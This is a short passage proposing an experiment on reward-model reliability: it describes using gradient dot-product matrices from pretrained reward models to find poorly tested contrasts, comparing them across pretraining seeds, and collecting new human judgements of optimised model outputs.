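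The missing experiment looks feasible. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, and the smallest has 220 million parameters. For 22,000 comparisons, the matrix of dot products between gradients would take only about 2 gigabytes. A researcher could use it to estimate how poorly those comparisons test each of several thousand new contrasts, then check whether the worst-tested contrasts vary most across pretraining seeds.

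A positive result would show that the Jacobian can replace some expensive retraining, but both measures could still miss the same errors. The researcher would therefore also need fresh human judgements of outputs from optimised language models, including long summaries and lists. If the reward models agreed on those outputs and the standard errors computed from the Jacobian were small, but people still disliked the outputs, the problem would probably be the form of the reward or the choice model.
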